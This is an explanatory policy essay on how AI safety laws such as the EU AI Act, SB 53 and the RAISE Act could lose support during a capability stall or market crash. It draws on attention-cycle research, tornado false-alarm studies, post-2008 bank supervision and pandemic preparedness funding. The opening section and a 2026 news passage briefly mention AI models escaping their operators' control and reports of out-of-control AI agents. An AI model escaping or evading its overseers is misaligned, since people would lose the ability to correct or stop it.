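# Designing AI safety regulation that survives a period of disappointing capability progress

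## What counts as a disappointing period?

AI safety regulation is the set of laws, tests and public bodies governments use to try to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Most of it is recent. The first government testing body opened in 2023, and the main laws followed in 2024 and 2025. Unlike laws against drunk driving, the rules for the most capable AI systems rest largely on a forecast of how the technology will develop. Their drafters expected models to become capable enough within a few years to help someone build a biological weapon, break into a power grid's computers or escape their operators' control, and they wanted safeguards in place before then. If progress slows, share prices collapse or voters turn to other worries, legislators may weaken or repeal these laws, and may want them back a few years later.

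### What the rules apply to

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to make one, and as of December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge risk. For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a copy of a company network, or how much practical help it gives with a dangerous pathogen. The companies run most evaluations themselves. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, even if its name has changed. Britain's, the first, is now called the AI Security Institute.

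Three laws matter most here. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. All three determine which models they cover partly by a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The United States has no federal law of this kind.

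### Three kinds of disappointment

When people call AI a disappointment, they may mean that the technology has stopped improving, that investors have lost money, or that people have lost interest in it. Each has different consequences for regulation.

A capability stall is a period of a year or more in which the best AI models improve much more slowly than before. A market correction is a sharp fall in the value and funding of AI companies. Stock traders use "correction" more narrowly, for any drop of 10% from a recent high. Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue compared with others. The issue here is AI safety, which can lose attention while AI itself stays in the news.

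Recent history has an example of each one occurring without the other two, though the example of a stall is mild. For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival clearly beat it and OpenAI's own updates improved it only modestly, although competitors were catching up. Money and attention grew over the same period. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, passed one and then two trillion dollars in market value, and in November 2023 Britain gathered 28 countries at Bletchley Park for the first summit on AI safety.

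AI stocks can fall even while capabilities are improving. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply. Investors sold because AI had improved in a way that seemed to need fewer chips.

The salience of AI safety fell a few weeks later, while models were improving quickly and investment was at a record. The successor to the Bletchley summit, held in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its title, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities and not its safety.

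In the two "AI winters", progress, funding and interest all declined at about the same time. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had delivered little of what it had promised, and the British government ended support at all but a few universities. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, cut its grants at about the same time. In the 1980s, hopes rested on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut back again soon afterwards, and Japan ended its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1992 well short of its aims. In both winters, a handful of officials controlled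 much of the research funding and could withdraw it. Companies and their lenders now pay most of the cost, so a future winter would more likely begin with investors. The earlier winters don't show what happens to safety rules in such a period, because AI had none at the time.

The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is the opposite case, in which many people saw a stall that had not happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it little better than what they already had. Some complained so loudly about losing an older model that OpenAI restored it within days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, took the launch as further evidence that building bigger models no longer brought worthwhile gains. About two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions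 of a rapid take-off had proved wrong, turning one product's reception into a political argument against worrying about AI.

Measurements did not support the public's disappointment with GPT-5. METR, a group that tests how long a task AI can complete, estimated that GPT-5 could manage software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model four months earlier. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, did not flatten that autumn either. Epoch AI found that the record score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. The public had compared GPT-5 with its advertising and with the model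 they had used the week before, and neither comparison is a good way to spot a trend. This is why the definition of a stall includes "a year or more".

### Four scenarios

Progress and money can combine in several ways, and four of them are worth planning for.

| Scenario | Progress in AI | Money | Main strain on safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continues | Continues | Models outgrow the rules |
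| B | Continues | Falls | Companies short of cash press for relief |
| C | Stalls | Falls, or holds for a while | The forecast behind the rules looks wrong |
| D | Stalls, then rebounds | Falls or holds, then returns | Rules dropped during the stall are missing when progress resumes |

Salience has no column because it can rise or fall in any of the four. A serious accident would raise it during a stall, and a war or recession could lower it while models were improving rapidly.

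A rebound is a return to fast progress after a stall, possibly faster than before because computing power, money or users have built up in the meantime. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, recalls that many of the telecommunications companies behind the spending boom of the late 1990s went bankrupt, and that customers later found a use for the networks they had built. Someone with a new idea about AI could likewise find many data centres already built. The parallel is imperfect because optical fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a long stall would leave less useful hardware than a short one.

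Scenarios C and D are identical until the rebound in D, so a legislator two years into a stall cannot know which one she is in. If she repeals the rules on the grounds that AI has turned out to be ordinary, she is betting on C. That bet may be reasonable, but if it is wrong, the loss would fall mainly on people other than the legislators who made it.

B can also lead to C. Training and research need chips and electricity, and those need financing. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by UBS analysts that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that America expects to add in 2028. If computing power drives progress, a fall in the market could slow that progress a year or two later, when few people would still connect the two.

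### Where things stand in December 2026

AI capabilities are rising. The first reasoning model scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there would reach about 167 by November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the current top two models.

Share prices, by contrast, fell. Anthropic's shares dropped 9.1% on Friday 20 November, a day after they began trading in the largest public offering ever. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.3% that Friday and that the broader S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October high, while most stocks outside technology rose. Over the week the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and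 by Croucher's count its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value.

Analysts chiefly blamed the cost of money, politics and Nvidia. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists the Federal Reserve's first interest-rate rise in more than three years, which makes borrowing for data centres more expensive; the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher regulation of AI and a slower build-out of data centres; and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy. Croucher interprets the fall as a judgment on how the industry finances itself, since most of the largest American cloud companies now spend more cash than they bring in and borrow the difference. In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that a bubble was deflating and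 had much further to go. He emphasises questionable financing deals that he believes Huang had arranged to prop up demand for Nvidia's chips. These accounts differ on how bad the damage is, but none gives a slowdown in model progress as a cause.

The market has since recovered part of the loss, unevenly. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November and prices jumped. That week was Wall Street's strongest in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026), although the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). Selling returned on 4 December, when Nvidia lost 7.8% and the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187, about 7% above its 20 November close.

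Worries about OpenAI's revenue contributed to that last fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, after a muted response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. This looks like a repeat of GPT-5, since GPT-6.2 shares the top of Epoch's index with Fable 5.2. But the muted response has some basis. Hong tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Test scores can rise while customers notice little improvement. A legislator who goes by sales and headlines could then mistake scenario B for scenario C.

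The present is closest to scenario B, with some reservations. A company that has just completed a record share offering is not short of funds, and Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion, was more than double that of a year earlier. So far share prices have fallen much more clearly than spending has. If prices recover by spring, the autumn of 2026 will look like scenario A with one bad month.

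Public attention to AI is high, and the usual order of events has partly reversed, with investors selling AI shares in part because they expected more regulation. Companies can therefore argue that safety rules destroy value. The midterm campaigns focused heavily on data centres, which push up household electricity bills, and voters angry about their bills may lose interest once construction slows. Baker cites a case in which California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product without sufficient safeguards, pointing to the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face and of an Australian government website. But incidents like these would continue to worry people during a stall, because the models that caused them already exist.

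### Survival and legitimacy

Survival and legitimacy are the two ways to judge whether a rule has come through such a period. A rule survives if it stays in force and someone still applies it, and a public body survives if it keeps its budget, staff and powers. A rule is legitimate if those it binds and those it protects accept that it is justified and fairly made.

A rule can survive for a long time without legitimacy. In January 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel. The embargo ended that March, but the limit lasted, with some loosening in 1987, until 1995. By then drivers on many highways were routinely breaking it. Supporters had later argued that slower traffic killed fewer people, but this never won over the drivers. Conversely, a testing body that everyone respects may lose its funding in general budget cuts,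 even though no one objected to its work.

For AI, the two tests differ most during a stall. Suppose SB 53 is still on the books in 2030, after three years of flat capabilities. Developers who think the forecast behind it has failed could keep publishing safety plans that nobody inside the company reads and define "critical incident" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. The statute would have survived, but it would be nearly useless in a rebound, because evaluations and incident reports depend on companies handing over models and admitting to problems in good faith.

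A law's survival is not always a success. If a stall in capability progress proves permanent, some of these rules should be scaled back, and a law designed so that no one could ever cut it back would give the companies it binds a fair complaint.

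## Why would safety rules lose support?

The fullest account of how a pause in progress could undo AI safety rules comes from Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He set it out in August 2024, in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*. In outline, it runs:

1. Progress may pause, because investors lose patience or because the current technical approach reaches a limit, but the pause will probably be temporary.
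2. With few new dangers in the news, policymakers relax, while companies press them to drop safeguards so that progress can resume.
3. People who warned of fast-growing danger look like the boy who cried wolf, and policymakers come to distrust their old proposals and any new ones.
4. Meanwhile computing power gets cheaper, the supply of energy and trained researchers grows, and more people build AI into their work.
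5. When progress resumes it can therefore be abrupt, and it may come from a new kind of system that existing safeguards do not fit.

Support for the rules would then be weakest shortly before they were most needed. To show why cheaper computing matters, Leicht imagines that today's language models had arrived when computing cost a hundredth as much. Developers would have improved them much faster, leaving legislators much less time to react. Wider use would also shorten the time to react. The faults of early chatbots did little damage because few people depended on them, but a model released after a pause would go straight into customer service, office software and voice assistants that people already rely on.

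The claim about computing is the weakest. Leicht expected chips to keep getting cheaper because so many industries buy them, but AI companies now account for most of Nvidia's sales. A long slump in AI spending could therefore slow the development of new chips too, which would make a rebound less sudden.

That first essay concerns scenario D, in which progress stalls and then rebounds. A year later, in *Bubble Politics* (2025), Leicht turned to scenario B, in which share prices fall and progress continues, which could damage the reputations of experts on frontier AI. These experts gained influence with officials by predicting faster progress than most people expected, citing the most striking test results and investment figures. If the market falls, officials may decide that the experts were wrong, even though a share price doesn't measure what a model can do. Leicht thinks policy on catastrophic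 risks is especially vulnerable, because it relies on forecasts of the fastest progress and neither party naturally supports it. Many on the right dislike regulation, and many on the left doubt that AI is improving as fast as Silicon Valley says.

His advice changed between the two essays. In 2024 he urged advocates to hedge their forecasts, say openly that a plateau was possible, and focus on giving regulators the staff and tools to follow the field, since that would be useful on any forecast. By 2025 he thought it was too late to hedge, because sceptics would quote every qualification as proof that the bubble was bursting. He suggested that advocates keep quiet after a crash until interest returned.

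### How attention rises and falls

Leicht assumes that political interest fades when nothing new happens. The economist Anthony Downs described that pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) and called it the issue-attention cycle. He thought that public alarm rises and falls largely independently of how bad the problem is. At first, some experts worry about an existing harm that few other people notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would require, including giving up arrangements from which many of them benefit. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening or dull, and a newer issue draws attention away. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

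Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and was not exciting in itself. AI safety meets the first two conditions, since AI systems have seriously harmed few people so far and many people find them useful. It doesn't meet the third while new models keep startling people. If capability progress stalled, AI safety would fit Downs's description more closely.

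He also believed that the agencies and programmes governments create at the peak of public interest almost always outlive that interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had one clear peak decade. In the five areas where the years before and after the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. After a peak, the government mostly replaced existing organisations with new ones that had similar tasks.

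This is less reassuring than it sounds. The federal government grew over most of the period, so later decades would have been busier anyway, and Peters and Hogwood counted abolitions as activity along with foundings. Downs's own example was that the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the 1960s "War on Poverty", still existed, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981.

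Accidents can bring attention back to safety. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws notice to a problem. Thomas Birkland later gave it a narrower, measurable definition: a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, cites the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a successful example. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which still governs oil spills though public attention faded long ago. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own explanation. In any field, a single event is rarely enough. Pressure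 usually builds over several, and the opportunity for change ends once the media and the public move on.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls* (March 2025), Leicht doubted that AI accidents would build support for safety rules. Near-misses rarely make national news, even when a test catches a dangerous model just in time. Investigators may need months to learn that AI helped with a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and by then few people are paying attention. The first AI shock to reach voters might also concern something minor, such as a faked video, and politicians would take fixed positions on that issue.

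Events in 2026 only partly support his view. The hacking of Hugging Face and of an Australian government website killed nobody, yet people took notice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, describes growing public anxiety as reports of out-of-control AI agents mounted. This looks more like the slow accumulation described in the research on disasters than one great shock. *Warning shots*, a forum post by someone who has followed the subject for more than fifteen years, likewise reports that concern has risen very fast since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe.

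New models also attract attention when nothing has gone wrong. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of a think tank that tries to raise concern about AI among policymakers, credits the release of Claude Fable 5 with a brief period of attention. The writer admits having an interest in saying so. If the claim is right, a stall would remove one source of attention.

### Do failed warnings cost trust?

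Tornado warnings in the United States offer the best evidence on how people respond to repeated false alarms, because forecasters issue so many warnings and about three in four are false alarms. A warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The false alarm rate varies from place to place, so researchers can test whether people who hear more false alarms protect themselves less.

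*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries across the country from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between areas. Simmons and Sutter had no data on who took shelter, so they could only infer that people had ignored the warnings.

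For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of each storm, what they had done. In their data, each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms cut the odds that a resident took any protective action by about 18%. Yet residents seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency in the area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the rating was unrelated to how they behaved. The researchers urged caution about the result because they could not explain how a rate that people misjudged had influenced them.

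A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed more than 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. But the average share was about 87%, and for nearly a third of the participants every recent warning in their county had been false. With so many people near the maximum, an effect would have been hard to detect.

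Findings on hurricanes tend to match those of the larger study. In 1996 South Carolina evacuated its coast for two storms, Bertha and Fran, that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow (1998) studied, with Susan Cutter, how residents responded to the repeated orders. In their review of the field, Trainor and colleagues list this work among several studies that found no cry-wolf effect.

False alarms probably do some harm, but people forgive many of them. Legislators may be less forgiving. A tornado warning sends a household to the basement for a short time, and nobody profits from discrediting the forecasters. An AI safety rule costs companies money every year, so their lobbyists would have good reason to remind legislators of a failed forecast.

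Forecasters who try too hard to avoid false alarms miss more real disasters. American forecasters missed more tornadoes after they set out to reduce false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017). For volcanoes, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts an evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, which later reviewers judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn people before the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. It recommends presenting an alert as a raised risk and being open about uncertainty, which is close to what Leicht advised in 2024.

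AI has already had one famous false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still mock the episode. Governments nonetheless passed AI laws within five years, though few of the officials who wrote them had been paying attention in 2019.

When a warning is heeded and little goes wrong, people can conclude that it was hype, as many did after the Year 2000 problem. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 little went wrong. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and American intelligence lost some spy-satellite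 data for a few days.

The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare for the Y2K bug also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and ran software that suppliers had already fixed. It is likely that the repairs prevented serious failures and that some of the spending was waste.

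The loss of credibility came too late to hurt the repairs, which had a fixed deadline and were already finished. AI safety rules have no such deadline. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in testing and removes it before release, the public sees only a model that did no harm, and legislators will keep deciding each year whether the testing was worth the cost.

### Have rules weakened because of disappointment?

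Several safety rules gave way while AI was improving quickly, which suggests that disappointing progress is not the main reason rules lose support. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. OpenAI had announced a much stronger reasoning model, o3, only a month earlier, and on the day of the revocation DeepSeek released the model that would cause Nvidia's share price to fall. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and his party's platform described the order as an obstacle to innovation. Because the order was a presidential directive and not an act of Congress, he could revoke it on his own.

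The European Union also delayed some of its rules during rapid progress. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Google had released Gemini 3, one of the strongest models of the time, the day before. In 2026 the European Parliament and national governments agreed to move the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as toys. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but European leaders also feared falling behind America and China. The duties on the most powerful models, which depend most on forecasts of danger, stayed on schedule.

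Fast progress can itself turn politicians against regulation, because each new model makes falling behind a rival look more dangerous. California's experience fits this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, seventeen days after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, less than eight weeks after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. The disappointment did not stop SB 53, though the bill's milder terms probably mattered more than the mood.

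None of these cases involved a real stall in capability progress, so they cannot show whether a stall would erode support for safety rules more. They do show that the rules have opponents even when progress is strong. Leicht's argument requires only that a stall would weaken the defenders' case.

The federal government was removing AI rules in 2025 even though most Americans favoured them. Gallup found that year that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 50% in 2025. Such wide support for rules has little effect if few people vote on the issue.

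Even the greater alarm of autumn 2026 has not protected every institution. ABC News described the public's anxiety in a story about the American testing body, which then had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But the anxiety grew while AI shares were falling, so a market correction does not automatically calm people.

### A crash could bring harsher rules

A crash might increase the demand for regulation. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht himself expects a crash to make anti-AI populism more attractive on both the right and the left. This sentiment was already visible in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms also fits, but the crash cannot explain it because the worst of the sell-off came later.

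American history supports the prediction up to a point. Congress created the modern system of securities regulation in 1933 and 1934, after the crash of 1929. It tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, after the dot-com collapse and the Enron fraud, and passed the Dodd-Frank Act on banking in 2010, after the financial crisis. Each law dealt with what voters blamed for their losses. After an AI crash, they would probably blame the financing of data centres, high electricity bills and lost jobs, and few would blame a failure to test whether models could help people make biological weapons.

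Disappointing progress could lead to harsher rules for the AI industry and weaker safety testing at the same time. A politician who wants to punish the industry can say that its talk of dangerous machines was a sales pitch, and that the people who repeated it were fools. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post, predicts this reaction and expects many funders to leave safety research. It recommends working more closely with people who study present harms, such as chatbots that manipulate their users. This alliance might get safety testing into a populist bill, though the testing would have to compete with popular causes for money and time.

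### When a rule ought to lapse

Some sceptics would welcome a loss of support for safety rules. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, objects that politicians of all parties, including critics of the industry, now make policy on the assumption that AI will transform society. If that assumption fails, or AI turns out to be a normal technology whose effects spread slowly, rules that rest on it impose burdens for no benefit, and legislators ought to drop them. A stall caused by a basic limit of today's models would also put the worst dangers further off, leaving more time to prepare.

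The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A stall would undermine a rule that exists only because people expected models to gain some ability by 2030, but not a rule about hacking that models can already do. Before repealing anything, a legislature would need to tell these two kinds of rule apart, which it can do only if the drafters wrote down the danger each rule was meant to address.

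The public may be readier than politicians to accept that a warning can be justified even if the predicted event never happens. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, over 80% described a predicted event that did not happen. More than three-quarters of those went on, unprompted, to say whether the warning had been justified. If advocates explain their reasons and how likely they think the harm is when they propose a rule, voters can later decide that it was a reasonable precaution and drop the rule without concluding that the next warning is worthless.

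## How did earlier safety rules fade?

There has not been a long quiet period since governments began writing AI safety rules, but bank supervision and pandemic preparedness have been through several. In both fields, a disaster led to strict rules or large budgets. After years without another, politicians loosened the rules or let the funding shrink, and then the next disaster came. This happened even though voters had seen banks collapse and epidemics kill people. Most of the harms that AI safety rules address have never happened, so those rules would probably be easier to weaken.

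### Bank supervision after 2008

By 2010 the US government had spent hundreds of billions of dollars rescuing banks. That year's Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to any banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to hold more capital against losses and more assets they could sell quickly if depositors withdrew their money. They also had to undergo regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined severe recession, and to plan for their own orderly closure.

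The danger then seemed to pass. Regulators closed 157 American banks in 2010 and none in 2018. Regional banks complained that the $50 billion threshold covered lenders too small to threaten the financial system. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise it to $250 billion. Congress did so in May 2018, but let the Fed apply the standards to banks above $100 billion if it saw a need. Many Democrats voted for the change, which passed the Senate 67 to 31 and the House 258 to 159 (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018, *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*). Even Barney Frank, co-author of the 2010 act, had come to think $50 billion was too low.

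The Fed then loosened its own supervision. In July 2018 it raised the asset threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed Silicon Valley Bank's move into that group by at least three years. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Fed's later review, examiners said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one, although no written policy required it. The hours scheduled for supervising Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In 2021 staff dropped a planned action over the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

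Meanwhile the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It took large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The bank, which had about $212 billion in assets, had crossed the $100 billion line in 2021, but the rules allowed such a long transition that its first stress test by the Fed would have come in 2024.

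Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published that April. It blamed four things:

1. The bank's directors and managers did not control its risks.
2. Supervisors did not see how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew.
3. When they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.
4. The looser rules after 2018, and a less assertive style of supervision, got in their way.

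Barr's staff acknowledged that they wrote the review in under seven weeks and with hindsight. Barr had helped draft Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official, so he was not a neutral judge of the fourth point.

Critics reply that the old rules might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The reviewers partly agreed. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes them as saying that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* instead blames inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises.

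Under the old rules, the bank would have needed enough easily sold assets to cover thirty days of withdrawals in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that it had 91% of the required amount in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023. The February gap was about $14 billion, roughly a third of what depositors took out in one day. The bank would have passed a companion test of its longer-term funding. Counting its bond losses would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum. An earlier stress test might not have helped much either, because the Fed's harshest scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

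The old rules would therefore not have covered a run of that size, but they might have prevented it. A bank that had to publish a shortfall every quarter would have had to raise money or change its investments much earlier, and more examiners would have been watching. The number of people assigned to the bank rose from about 8 to 20 when the large-bank team finally took over in 2021.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, has since commissioned a second review from a consulting firm, Starling. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), the review's first findings are that staff knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, that a culture of caution held them back, and that the 2018 law did not cause the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee noted in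 a letter that the Fed's inspector general, like Barr, had faulted the looser rules. The Fed has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Even if Starling is right about the delay, stricter requirements might still have made the bank safer.

The Fed is loosening bank supervision again, less than four years after the failure. Bowman planned to cut its supervision division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. In February, its examiners began reviewing old warnings to banks with the aim of dropping some (Bloomberg Tax, *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*, 2026). The share of large banks that the Fed rates as well managed rose from under 40% in 2024 to about 80% in 2026. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* attributes the jump to a change in the standard.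 The Fed also plans to raise size thresholds again (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026).

Bowman's case has some merit. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fewer warnings might work better if examiners enforced them. But a supervisor who wants to do less can make the same argument, and it will be hard to tell which kind of supervisor is making it until another bank gets into trouble.

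### Panic and neglect

Public-health officials call their version of this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect. Emergency money arrives during an outbreak, but afterward there is less yearly funding to keep laboratories, stockpiles and trained staff ready.

American spending on preparedness first jumped because of terrorism. Federal grants that help state health departments prepare for emergencies rose from under $100 million in 2001 to about $940 million in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists. SARS, a new coronavirus, killed 774 people worldwide in 2003 but nobody in the United States, and affected the American budget less than the fear of bird flu did two years later.

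| Crisis | Money from Congress | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SARS (2003) and bird flu (2005) | $6.1 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006 | Yearly grants to states fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million by 2019 |
| Swine flu (2009) | About $7.7 billion | The national stockpile gave out some 85 million N95 respirators and held about 12 million usable ones in early 2020 |
| Ebola (2014) | $5.4 billion | Officials moved about $500 million to the Zika virus in 2016; by 2018 the Centers for Disease Control planned to cut its outbreak work from 49 countries to 10 |
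| COVID-19 (2020) | Trillions for the response, but not the $65 billion preparedness plan that the White House proposed in 2021 | Grants to states rose only to $735 million, less than half the 2002 figure after inflation |

Swine flu is the closest parallel to a disappointing period in AI, because it turned out milder than the disaster governments had prepared for. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than six million people. The press mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for years. French officials then let the state's stock of face masks shrink from more than 1.5 billion in 2009 to under 150 million in early 2020. A committee of the Council of Europe accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the danger. WHO, which was also short of money after the financial crisis, cut its budget for outbreaks and emergencies by about half for 2014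 and 2015, as Ebola was spreading in West Africa.

Research funding followed the same pattern. Scientists in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to pay for them. Nobody knows whether the vaccine would have protected people against COVID-19, which a related virus causes, but the trials would at least have provided early safety data on a coronavirus vaccine.

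Political decisions and public trust evidently contributed to the death toll of COVID-19, as well as these cuts. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for preparedness, and both did badly. Countries also do not always neglect their preparations once an epidemic has passed. Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics in 2004, after SARS had killed dozens of people there, and still had it in working order when COVID-19 arrived sixteen years later. Taiwan also had reason to distrust early reports from mainland China.

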